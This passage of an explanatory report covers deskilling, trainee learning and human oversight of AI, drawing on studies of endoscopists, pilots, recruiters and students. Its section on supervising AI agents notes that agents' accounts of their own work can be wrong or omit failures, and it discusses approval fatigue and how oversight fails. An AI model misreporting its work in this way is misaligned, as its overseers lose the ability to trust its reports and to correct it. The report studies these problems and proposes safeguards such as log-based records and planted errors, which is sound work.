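Airline pilots have a smaller minimum. They can't fly passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This keeps them in practice for two short but critical parts of a flight. It doesn't cover most of the skills pilots need when something fails high above the ocean, as it did on Air France 447, or the thinking that Casner's pilots found hard.

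In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more hand flying in normal operations and training. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But Gan and Gan report that the agency still had no way to ensure that pilots trained on automation could fly well by hand when the Department of Transportation's inspector general audited it in 2016. Nor was it in a good position to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

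van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in which doctors do routine work or simulations without the AI, and to measure performance with and without AI separately. The second proposal is the more convincing. The Polish centres already had the equivalent of AI-off practice, because 648 of the 1,382 examinations after the AI arrived, or 47%, were done without it. If those doctors did lose skill, then working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, doctors also kept working in rooms without AI, and their unaided detection held up. Simply switching off the AI for part of the week may or may not be enough, and a hospital that doesn't measure the result won't know.

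When doctors practise on patients without the device, they will also find adenomas in about five fewer of every 100 patients, if the device helps as much as it did in the veterans' hospitals. Simulation avoids this problem. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and others in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases people meet in ordinary work.

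A test on recorded cases would also make it easier to measure individual doctors. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations by one doctor before the AI arrived, and another 800 afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 Polish doctors together did only 795 before the AI arrived, or about 42 each. But a doctor could watch a few hundred short recordings with known answers in a day or two, and repeat the test with new recordings every year. This would test whether the doctor still notices a growth on the screen, but not whether the doctor still moves the camera carefully enough to bring it into view.

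## Whether beginners still become experts

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before AI began marking adenomas for them. A trainee who starts this year may rarely work without it, and may never build the skill those doctors were at risk of losing. This never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling, because a hospital can compare a veteran's detection rate with an earlier one, but a trainee has no earlier rate. The hospital would have to compare trainees with people who trained without AI, and there may soon be no such people.

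Beginners can miss out on learning in two ways. Some have a job but let AI do the thinking they would have learned from. Others are never hired, because AI does the work that employers used to hire beginners for.

### How junior work pays for training

Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning the expert can use it but can't fully write it down. A banker may notice that a company's accounts look odd before being able to say why. Beginners pick up this knowledge mainly by working beside someone who has it, which takes the expert's time and costs money.

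Employers have a reason not to pay for beginners' training. In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano recalls Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. Beginners usually can't pay either. As the economist Enrique Ide notes in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a lender can't repossess what someone has learned, so it makes poor collateral for a loan.

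Beginners therefore cover the cost of their training by working for less than their work brings in. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which lets it recover the cost of training before the associate can leave. In an invented example, a junior brings in $150,000 a year and costs the firm $100,000 in pay and $40,000 in a senior colleague's time, leaving a profit of $10,000. If AI then does $60,000 worth of that work for almost nothing, and the firm has no other work for the junior, it loses $50,000 a year on each junior it trains.

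This bargain can hold even when the routine work teaches little. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane imagines an apprentice sculptor in ancient Athens who spends his day fetching timber, hauling marble and cleaning up. This work teaches him little about sculpture, but it earns him a place in the workshop. If a machine hauled the marble, he would have less drudgery but might also lose his place.

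### The surgeon's second pair of hands

Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes something similar in operating theatres. In an open operation, a surgeon needs someone to hold tissue aside, cut and stitch, and trainees take on more of the operation as they improve. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control several instruments alone from a console. Beane observed both kinds of surgery over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The robot greatly reduced the trainees' part in the work, and only a minority of them became competent with it. Those who did had bent the rules by specialising earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsing away from patients, and operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

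The robot makes no decisions and doesn't take over the expert's job. The senior surgeon operates throughout and stays in practice, as a pilot does with a head-up display. A hospital that chose only tools that keep experts doing the work themselves would have approved the robot, and it would still have run short of people to replace those experts. A copilot for a senior worker can deprive a junior of practice just as an autopilot can, because the junior used to do the copilot's job. Autor and Manyika's case for collaboration concerns people who are already experts, and it leaves open how trainees will learn.

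### Learning from weaker mentors

Ide models how an economy changes when machines do the work of beginners. In the model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each needs several routine tasks done by novices or machines. Novices learn by working for an expert and, in the simplest version, become exactly as skilled as that expert. The economy grows because the best experts each train several novices, which spreads their methods.

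Growth in this model can fall even if no entry-level job disappears. Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year and the best firms take 60 of them. AI then lets those firms manage with 30, and the other 30 find jobs at weaker firms that had trouble recruiting. All 100 still have work, and output rises because AI is better than novices at the tasks it takes over. But only 30 of the next generation's mentors, instead of 60, have learned from the best people, and those mentors pass on what they know to the generation after that.

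A senior partner who replaces a junior with software saves money now, while the loss falls on the people that junior would have trained later. Novices would like to prevent this by offering to work for less. At the most sought-after firms they can't, because they already work very long hours for their pay, and in Ide's model their wages can't fall below zero. Ide shows that total welfare can fall as a result.

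The 2025 version of the paper puts a number on the loss. Let *g* be the economy's growth rate before the change, *a* the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, *x* the share of growth that comes from the spread of tacit knowledge, θ a measure of how widely experts differ in skill, and *T* the years a person spends at each career stage. Annual growth then falls, in percentage points, by

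100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)].

Ide sets *g* at 2%, *x* at 65%, θ at 0.5 and *T* at 20 years. With these values, automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points. With 30% automated, output is 7% to 12% higher within a decade than without the automation, but 16% to 20% lower after a century.

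These figures show how a small yearly loss can outgrow a large early gain, but they are not much use as a forecast. Ide calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they leave out new kinds of junior work and any boost AI gives to innovation. They also treat AI as a single improvement, with no others for the next hundred years.

AI can also increase the number of juniors an expert trains. Suppose a partner runs three projects with four juniors on each, and AI cuts the need to three juniors per project but saves the partner enough time to run five projects. The partner now trains 15 people instead of 12. Ide finds that this happens only if machines are much better than novices and need much less supervision, and interprets the early evidence on generative AI as pointing to fewer juniors. In the model, automating tasks that don't give novices useful contact with an expert doesn't harm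 learning and may even help it.

### The floor and the ceiling

Garicano and Luis Rayo ask when a senior worker would still find it worthwhile to take on an apprentice. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI has two opposite effects. It raises the level of skill an apprentice needs to be useful, because one who can do only what AI does is worth nothing to the senior worker. It also increases how much a trained person can produce.

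Whether beginners still become experts depends on what Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, call the expertise leverage ratio. This is the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training careers are certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, senior workers have less knowledge left to sell to novices, the training period shrinks, and further advances in AI can make the career path collapse.

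Suppose a novice who barely beats the AI produces $100,000 a year and a trained lawyer produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, so the apprenticeship is viable. With better AI, a novice must produce $150,000 to beat it. If the trained lawyer's output rises only to $350,000, the ratio drops to 2.3, and the apprenticeship may no longer be viable. If the lawyer's output rises to $450,000, the ratio is still 3. When AI comes close to matching a fully trained worker without making that worker more productive, the ratio approaches 1.

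In Kellogg Insight's law-firm example, associates start on harder work and finish their training sooner. But the partners get fewer profitable years from each associate, so they have less reason to hire any.

An advocate of full delegation could argue that training beginners will no longer matter if AI can soon do the expert's job equally well. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI is much less helpful with decisions under real uncertainty, such as a case unlike any the courts have seen, and that the user's own expertise largely determines whether it helps at all. Nobody can settle this yet, but stopping training too soon would be a worse mistake than continuing it too long. Training someone who turns out not to be needed wastes several years of that person's effort. A profession that stops training people and later finds it needs them has to wait many years for new ones, and it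 may have few people left who can teach them.

### When AI does the learner's work

The economic models assume that beginners who keep their jobs go on learning. Experiments test whether they do when AI is available to help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. Those who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50%, and the rest averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

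More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, so they were beginners only at Trio. The result is evidence about experienced staff learning a new tool, and it doesn't directly show how AI affects someone learning to program. It also comes from a single session of about an hour.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

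| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
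| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. They took only a few minutes longer than those who handed everything over to the AI. However, these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked how a library works may simply be people who learn well.

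Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested many more people on simpler work. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided.

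| Trial | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who couldn't solve the early problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group that could ask AI for the answers. The second trial used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. People who had used AI were also more likely to skip problems, though in the second trial that difference could be due to chance. Since nobody lost money by skipping, Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had become less willing to struggle. AI use may therefore have reduced people's effort more than their ability. The effect may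 also be temporary, since the researchers only tested people immediately afterward.

In the second trial, participants also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, although both had done all the work themselves. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't pick up. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

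A school trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided which kind of help each pupil got. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 secondary-school pupils different ways to practise mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils whose GPT-4 chatbot was instructed to give hints and withhold solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam.

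So the design of the tool made a real difference, and changing it took only a set of instructions to the same model. The result also shows how little a supervisor can learn from a trainee's output. Both AI groups looked much better than the others while they had help, but neither kept its advantage in the exam.

It is less clear how long such losses last. The review cites a trial of 120 students by Barcaui (2025). Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, and a temporary drop in effort would not explain a gap after that long.

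### When people learn from AI

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI on the job comes from customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 of them and found that they resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the AI's suggestions than without them. During unplanned outages, agents who had worked with the AI for some time still did better than before they had it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept more of the gain.

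This is hard to reconcile with the idea that following an AI's suggestions always prevents learning. Agents may have learned because they have many similar conversations a day, must read each suggestion before sending it, and see at once how the customer reacts. The AI had also learned from the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents. New agents could therefore repeatedly see what a very good colleague would have written, which is close to what an apprentice gets from a mentor. If AI can pass on tacit knowledge like this, Ide's estimate of the loss is too high, since it assumes that beginners need human experts for that.

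The result may not hold for harder work. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI and lost the added ability when they lost the AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton. A finished statistical analysis doesn't show most of the decisions behind it, so it may be harder to learn from than a short reply to a customer.

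Some trials with learners found clear gains from using AI. In one that Fan reviews, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to produce text lost their advantage when they had to work without it.

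The largest gain came from reversing the usual roles, so that the learner did the whole task and the AI commented afterwards, leaving no answer to copy. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which would take an average person to about the 84th percentile.

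People in these trials tended to learn when they had to produce or explain something themselves, but not when the AI gave them a result. Fan finds this interpretation plausible but warns that researchers have randomly assigned only the type of tool, never how much thinking a person does with it. The wider literature is also weak, with one review of 56 studies finding that only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they tested for.

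### Openings for the young

Beginners can learn from a first job only if they can get one. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, known as "Canaries", found that employment of young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others, while senior employment had not. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 at 19%. Hosseini and Lichtinger, cited by Ide, found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, and left senior employment unchanged.

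Garicano argues in lecture slides that basic AI makes inexperienced workers more productive when it serves as a copilot but replaces them when it runs on autopilot. This could explain both the call-centre result, where AI helped new agents, and the "Canaries" result, where it seemed to hurt young job-seekers. On this account, the choice between the two arrangements matters more to beginners than to experts.

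But the cause of the gap may be remote work rather than AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people also began to do from home in 2020, and beginners are harder to teach from a distance. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company by Emanuel and others, who found that young engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. A firm whose senior staff work from home might therefore hire fewer beginners even if it used no AI. Comparing exposed jobs that people still do in the office with those they do at home could help separate the explanations. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should be much smaller among the office jobs.

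Other studies find no general harm to young workers. Ide, Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and wages rose for younger workers as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the study's data are too coarse. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had spread widely and changed how people worked, but had little measurable effect on earnings. In Brazil, de Souza (2025) found that AI seemed to displace young office workers but help young production workers.

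None of these studies measures skill. Beginners who still get hired could be trained very well despite a 19% gap in employment, or could learn little because they hand their work to AI, even if there were no gap. The studies also don't follow the young people who missed out. Ide uses research from before generative AI to show why it matters where they go. In Spain, for instance, people who happened to start their careers at larger firms earned more for years afterwards, apparently in part because they learned more there.

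### Training designs

The most thoroughly tested way to protect learning is to change what the AI gives the learner. In the trials above, withholding solutions avoided a detectable loss on a later exam, and having the AI judge the learner's own attempt produced a large gain. But an AI can withhold too much, because beginners often don't know enough to act on a question like "What could you improve here?" In a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that 12% of students revised their work when the AI only prompted them to reflect on it, compared with 28% when it also gave specific instructions.

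Almost all of this testing took place in schools, universities and online experiments, so an employer that gave trainees an assistant that only offers hints would be making a reasonable guess from evidence about pupils. The employer would also have to stop trainees from opening another chatbot. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

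Other designs are still proposals. Rousse and Scapini describe in the *Journal of Expertise* an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship" in which human mentors guide how a novice uses AI, and call their answer exploratory. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could repay their employer by working longer at lower pay after training, or that governments could fund apprenticeships with grants or loans. He prefers a third option, in which universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the AI's level. Ide also raises the possibility of taxing or limiting tools that automate entry-level work, but warns that a subsidy should support places with good mentors, not just any junior job.

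Employers could also consider what a beginner would learn from a task when deciding whether to assign it to AI or a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that should affect who gets it, including how much damage a failure would do, whether that damage is reversible, and how easy the result is to check. By these criteria, the safest work to give an AI is also the safest work to give a beginner. A firm that considers only safety and cost will therefore start by automating the tasks its beginners practise on, and keep its people for tasks that a beginner shouldn't attempt.

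A firm that wanted its trainees to learn would set some of that safe work aside for them. Suppose a team has 2,000 routine contracts a year, and each takes a trainee an hour to review. Reserving one in ten would take 200 hours, or roughly five weeks of one person's time. The trainees could review each contract before seeing the AI's version, which would then serve as feedback. Nobody knows yet whether 200 contracts would be enough to teach someone to spot a missing clause. The firm could find out by testing its trainees every few months, without AI, on contracts with known faults.

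## Whether people can supervise a system that is rarely wrong

A trainee who learns to spot a missing clause may still overlook one years later, when supervising an AI that almost never leaves one out. Supervisors fail for three reasons that look alike from outside. Suppose an insurance clerk who reviews an AI's decisions on claims approves a payment ten times too large. She may have lost track of the situation, because the AI started handling a new kind of form that morning and nobody told her. She may have noticed that the figure looked odd but deferred to the AI because it is usually right. Or she may no longer be able to work out what the payment should be.

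Her employer can test for a loss of skill by giving her the same claim later, with full information, plenty of time and no AI answer. If she gets it right, she still has the skill, and more practice at assessing claims won't solve the problem. The Google employees who napped in their self-driving cars still knew how to drive. Losing track and deferring to the AI are failures of attention and judgement that can affect people who are still very good at the job.

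### Automation bias

Psychologists divide the errors that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine did not flag. They call it complacency when people monitor a machine too little because it seems to be working.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. It is partly a matter of priorities, since a busy person naturally neglects whatever seems to be going well. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias also occurs in experts, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevent it.

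In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated warning to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power. Employers should therefore not put much trust in what reviewers say about whether they check the AI's work.

The bias can be reduced. In some experiments, training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and people relied on the machine less blindly when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Complacency also fell sharply when the machine's reliability varied over time. A notice telling users to double-check the AI's output is probably one of the weaker remedies, because it changes neither their workload nor their incentive to check.

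### Recruiters with a better AI

If people relax when a machine seems reliable, a better AI could make them less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which choices were correct.

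He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, before the 32 that counted. Besides their usual hourly rate, they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% accurate AI and spent less time on each application. They also opened fewer sections of the applicants' CVs, though this difference was less clear. Their decisions were slightly worse on average, but this is the weakest result. The gap was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in the number of correct decisions could have been due to chance.

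More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They were more willing to overrule the AI, which helped when the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. With the perfect AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because any change to its advice was a mistake.

Dell'Acqua's experiment is good evidence that skilled people put in less effort when they believe the AI is better, over an hour of work in which they had some money at stake. It doesn't show what happens when a system is rarely wrong, since even the 85% AI was wrong about once in every seven applications. AI of any quality improved accuracy on average, and the group with the perfect AI did best, yet people sometimes retell the experiment as a warning against AI in general. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* which wrongly says that recruiters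 with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none.

### Why inattention can be rational

In the model behind the experiment, a recruiter uses the AI's signal to estimate how likely a candidate is to be good, then decides whether a careful look is worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of that look as a share of what a correct decision is worth to the recruiter. The recruiter looks carefully only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiters could have put in less effort without being lazy.

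Suppose half of the candidates are good, *C* is one fifth, and a careful look always gives the right answer. The model then gives these results.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

When the AI improves from 65% to 75%, the final decisions get worse. The recruiter is still better off, because the time saved is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. The firm may not think the trade is worthwhile, since a bad hire harms it far more than it harms the recruiter. The example overstates people's accuracy by assuming that they never make mistakes when they look carefully. If reviewers could make mistakes, a better AI would more often improve the final decisions.

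A firm that wants more checking can pay for it, but the right payment depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *c* be what one check costs the reviewer in time and effort, *e* the AI's error rate and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. If the firm rewards the reviewer only for errors caught, checking is worthwhile only if the reward is at least

*c* / (*e* × *d*).

Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every error. To cover the cost of checking on average, the reward for catching an error must be at least $100 when 10% of outputs are wrong, and $1,000 when 1% are. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the minimum reward at the 1% error rate rises to about $1,667.

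The firm spends an average of $10 per output checked at either error rate, because it pays the larger reward less often. But a reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day will find an error about once a week when 1% are wrong, and about once every ten weeks when 0.1% are. Few people would accept an income that irregular. A large reward also tempts reviewers to report errors that aren't there, and a reviewer who spoils correct outputs can easily do more harm than good when the AI is very accurate.

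Many firms can't reward people for catching errors, because they learn only whether the result turned out well. Suppose such a firm instead pays a bonus for every correct output. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect check raises the chance of a bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus must be $1,000 to cover a check that costs the worker $10. The firm then pays that bonus on every output, including the 99% that were already correct before the check.

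In a model by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, vigilance costs more as AI grows more reliable. They call the wider problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may hold back from using advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a better AI with an attentive reviewer would give the best result.

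The paradox is most serious when nobody can see whether a check took place. A hospital pays a radiologist for reading a scan whether or not it shows a tumour, and can ask for a written report as evidence of the reading. A firm that required similar evidence could pay the $10 directly. Such evidence is harder to get from a reviewer of AI output, because clicking "approve" looks the same after a careful check as after no check.

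### Small differences in checking ability

The same incentives affect people differently, depending on how good they are at finding mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI. A worker who delegates chooses how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task if the check finds an error. In the model, workers are rational and have no automation bias.

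In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Suppose the task takes enough effort that everyone prefers to delegate it. Workers who would catch less than about a quarter of the AI's errors, even with their best effort, don't find checking worthwhile, so they accept whatever the AI produces and their accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. A much better checker might catch 70% of the errors and finish with 83% of tasks right. Before AI, an employer would have seen no difference in their accuracy.

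On a task that takes less effort, two nearly identical workers can make opposite choices. If one would catch 34.7% of the AI's errors and the other 35.4% with the same effort, then with the model's numbers, the first does every task by hand and the second delegates every task. Neither gains by delegating half, because if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating the next. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 75% and 74%, but only the first still practices the work.

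Huang and colleagues infer that oversight may fail suddenly instead of declining slowly. A small improvement in the AI can make some workers stop checking, so better AI can lead to worse work. This happens because the employer loses more from a mistake than the worker does, nearly twice as much in their example. If the two had exactly the same interests, access to AI could not make the results worse.

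The sharp split comes partly from the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. Real workers face both easy and hard tasks, and would probably delegate some and keep others. But the model still gives employers a reason to test how well people find AI errors before asking them to supervise AI, since people who are good at a task are not always good at checking it.

### When firms stop asking for judgement

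An employer may also stop asking for careful work because of its cost. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that can't observe how hard its staff try. The firm can offer a well-paid job that demands judgement and careful verification, or a badly paid one that demands only passable work.

Suppose careful work always produces something worth $200. Passable work does so 80% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Careful work costs the worker $30 in effort, and passable work costs $20. The firm pays only for good results, and must offer at least $50 to make careful work as attractive to the worker as passable work. This leaves the firm $150. If it settled for passable work and paid just enough to cover the effort, it would make $140 on average, so it prefers careful work.

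Then AI reduces the effort of careful work to $25 and of passable work to $5. Coasting is now so easy that the firm would have to pay $100 to get careful work, leaving it only $100. It would earn $155 by settling for passable work, so it redesigns the job, and average output falls from $200 to $160. The worker loses a $20 surplus, while the firm gains only $5. Fahn and colleagues find that the firm's profits can fall too, for instance when workers adopt AI without asking.

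This is deskilling in Braverman's older sense, since the job changes even if the worker has forgotten nothing. It also follows from the assumption that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. That assumption seems right for a chatbot that drafts a plausible report in seconds and leaves the user to verify it. It may be wrong for a tool that points a reviewer to the three doubtful figures in the report, because that reduces the effort careful work takes.

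### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make supervision harder because the supervisor has to judge a long series of actions as well as a final answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user, who wants the task finished, is also the overseer who must decide whether each step is accurate and safe. People who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

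People supervising an agent also lose track of its earlier actions. Suppose an agent asks to open a file of customer records, then twenty steps later asks to send a report to an outside address. Each request looks ordinary by itself. Only someone who remembers the first will think to check whether the report contains customer data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces don't help people remember earlier steps, and that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them.

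People who oversee AI agents take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on the plan is risky because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong or leave out failures. Supervisors are also under pressure to approve quickly, because an agent gets nothing done while it waits for permission, and a supervisor who stops to think is visibly holding up the work.

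Careless approval may also affect later systems, because developers use people's feedback to train models. If a tired user approves a harmful step, the next model may learn that such steps are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. Their position paper brings together other people's research, much of it on chatbots and older kinds of automation, and doesn't measure how much harm approval fatigue causes in offices.

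People who stop approving every step may still be overseeing the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person whose action the system needs before it can produce a result and a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. A developer who lets an agent run but interrupts when something looks wrong may provide more oversight than one who approves every request out of habit. The number of approvals a company records is therefore a poor measure of how well its staff supervise agents.

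La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to identify what could go wrong when agents do office work. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generate 8,356 risk scenarios from 2,078 descriptions of computer-based job tasks. Erroneous actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3%. Both appeared mostly where an agent supported a worker, while scenarios in which the agent worked alone more often involved operational failures and financial losses.

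These percentages describe what a language model wrote, not how often anything happens. The prompt instructed the model to consider how people interact with agents, which probably increased the number of scenarios about skill and oversight. Forty-five workers rated 450 of the scenarios an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible scenario may still be rare. The researchers also used 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a test of AI agents to build their list of risk categories. The map is a useful checklist for a company that assumes a copilot arrangement is safe because a person is still involved.

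### Designs that protect attention

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests that software could engage people in the task before showing a recommendation, though the recruiter experiment didn't test this.

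The drawback of answering first is that the reviewer has to do the task, which uses up most of the time that delegation was meant to save. A firm could limit the extra work by requiring an independent answer in one case out of ten, chosen at random. When the AI is wrong, the firm could compare the reviewer's first answer with the final one. If the reviewer dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the problem is deference, but if the first answer was also wrong, the reviewer may lack the skill or some of the facts. A reviewer who answers first can still combine the two judgements badly, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did.

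Another approach is to plant errors. Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, so that screeners regularly have something to find. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and the firm secretly adds 40 more. A reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day then encounters about one error a day instead of one a week, and the smallest reward per error caught that makes a $10 check worthwhile falls from $1,000 to $200.

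The firm can also estimate its reviewers' catch rate more precisely. If they caught six of ten real errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 24 of 40 planted ones, the range narrows to roughly 43% to 75%. However, this shows only how well they catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An unforeseen failure may look quite different, which is the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. The firm must also remove every planted error before it does harm, which is easy with a draft contract but harder with an agent working on a live system.

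Selective escalation instead reduces the amount of checking. The AI handles most cases, and people review only those where an error is likely. Knowledge at Wharton reports that firms benefit when an AI's strengths and weaknesses are predictable, because people then know what to check. Suppose eight of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs fall within 100 cases that the firm can identify in advance. Checking only those cases takes a tenth of the effort of checking everything. A reviewer finds an error in about one case in 12, so the reward needed falls to $125, but the other two errors go undetected.

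Escalation works only if the signal that triggers it is good. If the AI decides which cases to escalate, nobody will check the ones where it is confidently wrong. The person who receives a case also hasn't followed it from the start. That matters little for an insurance claim with a complete file, but a great deal for an agent that stops on its fortieth step and asks what to do next. An agent that escalates should therefore supply a record of its actions taken from the system's logs instead of its own summary.

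Better interfaces can make supervision less tedious, though the evidence so far concerns how overseers feel about the work. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students in a university statistics course. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it, but they disliked the repetition and the lack of contact with students and one another. They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

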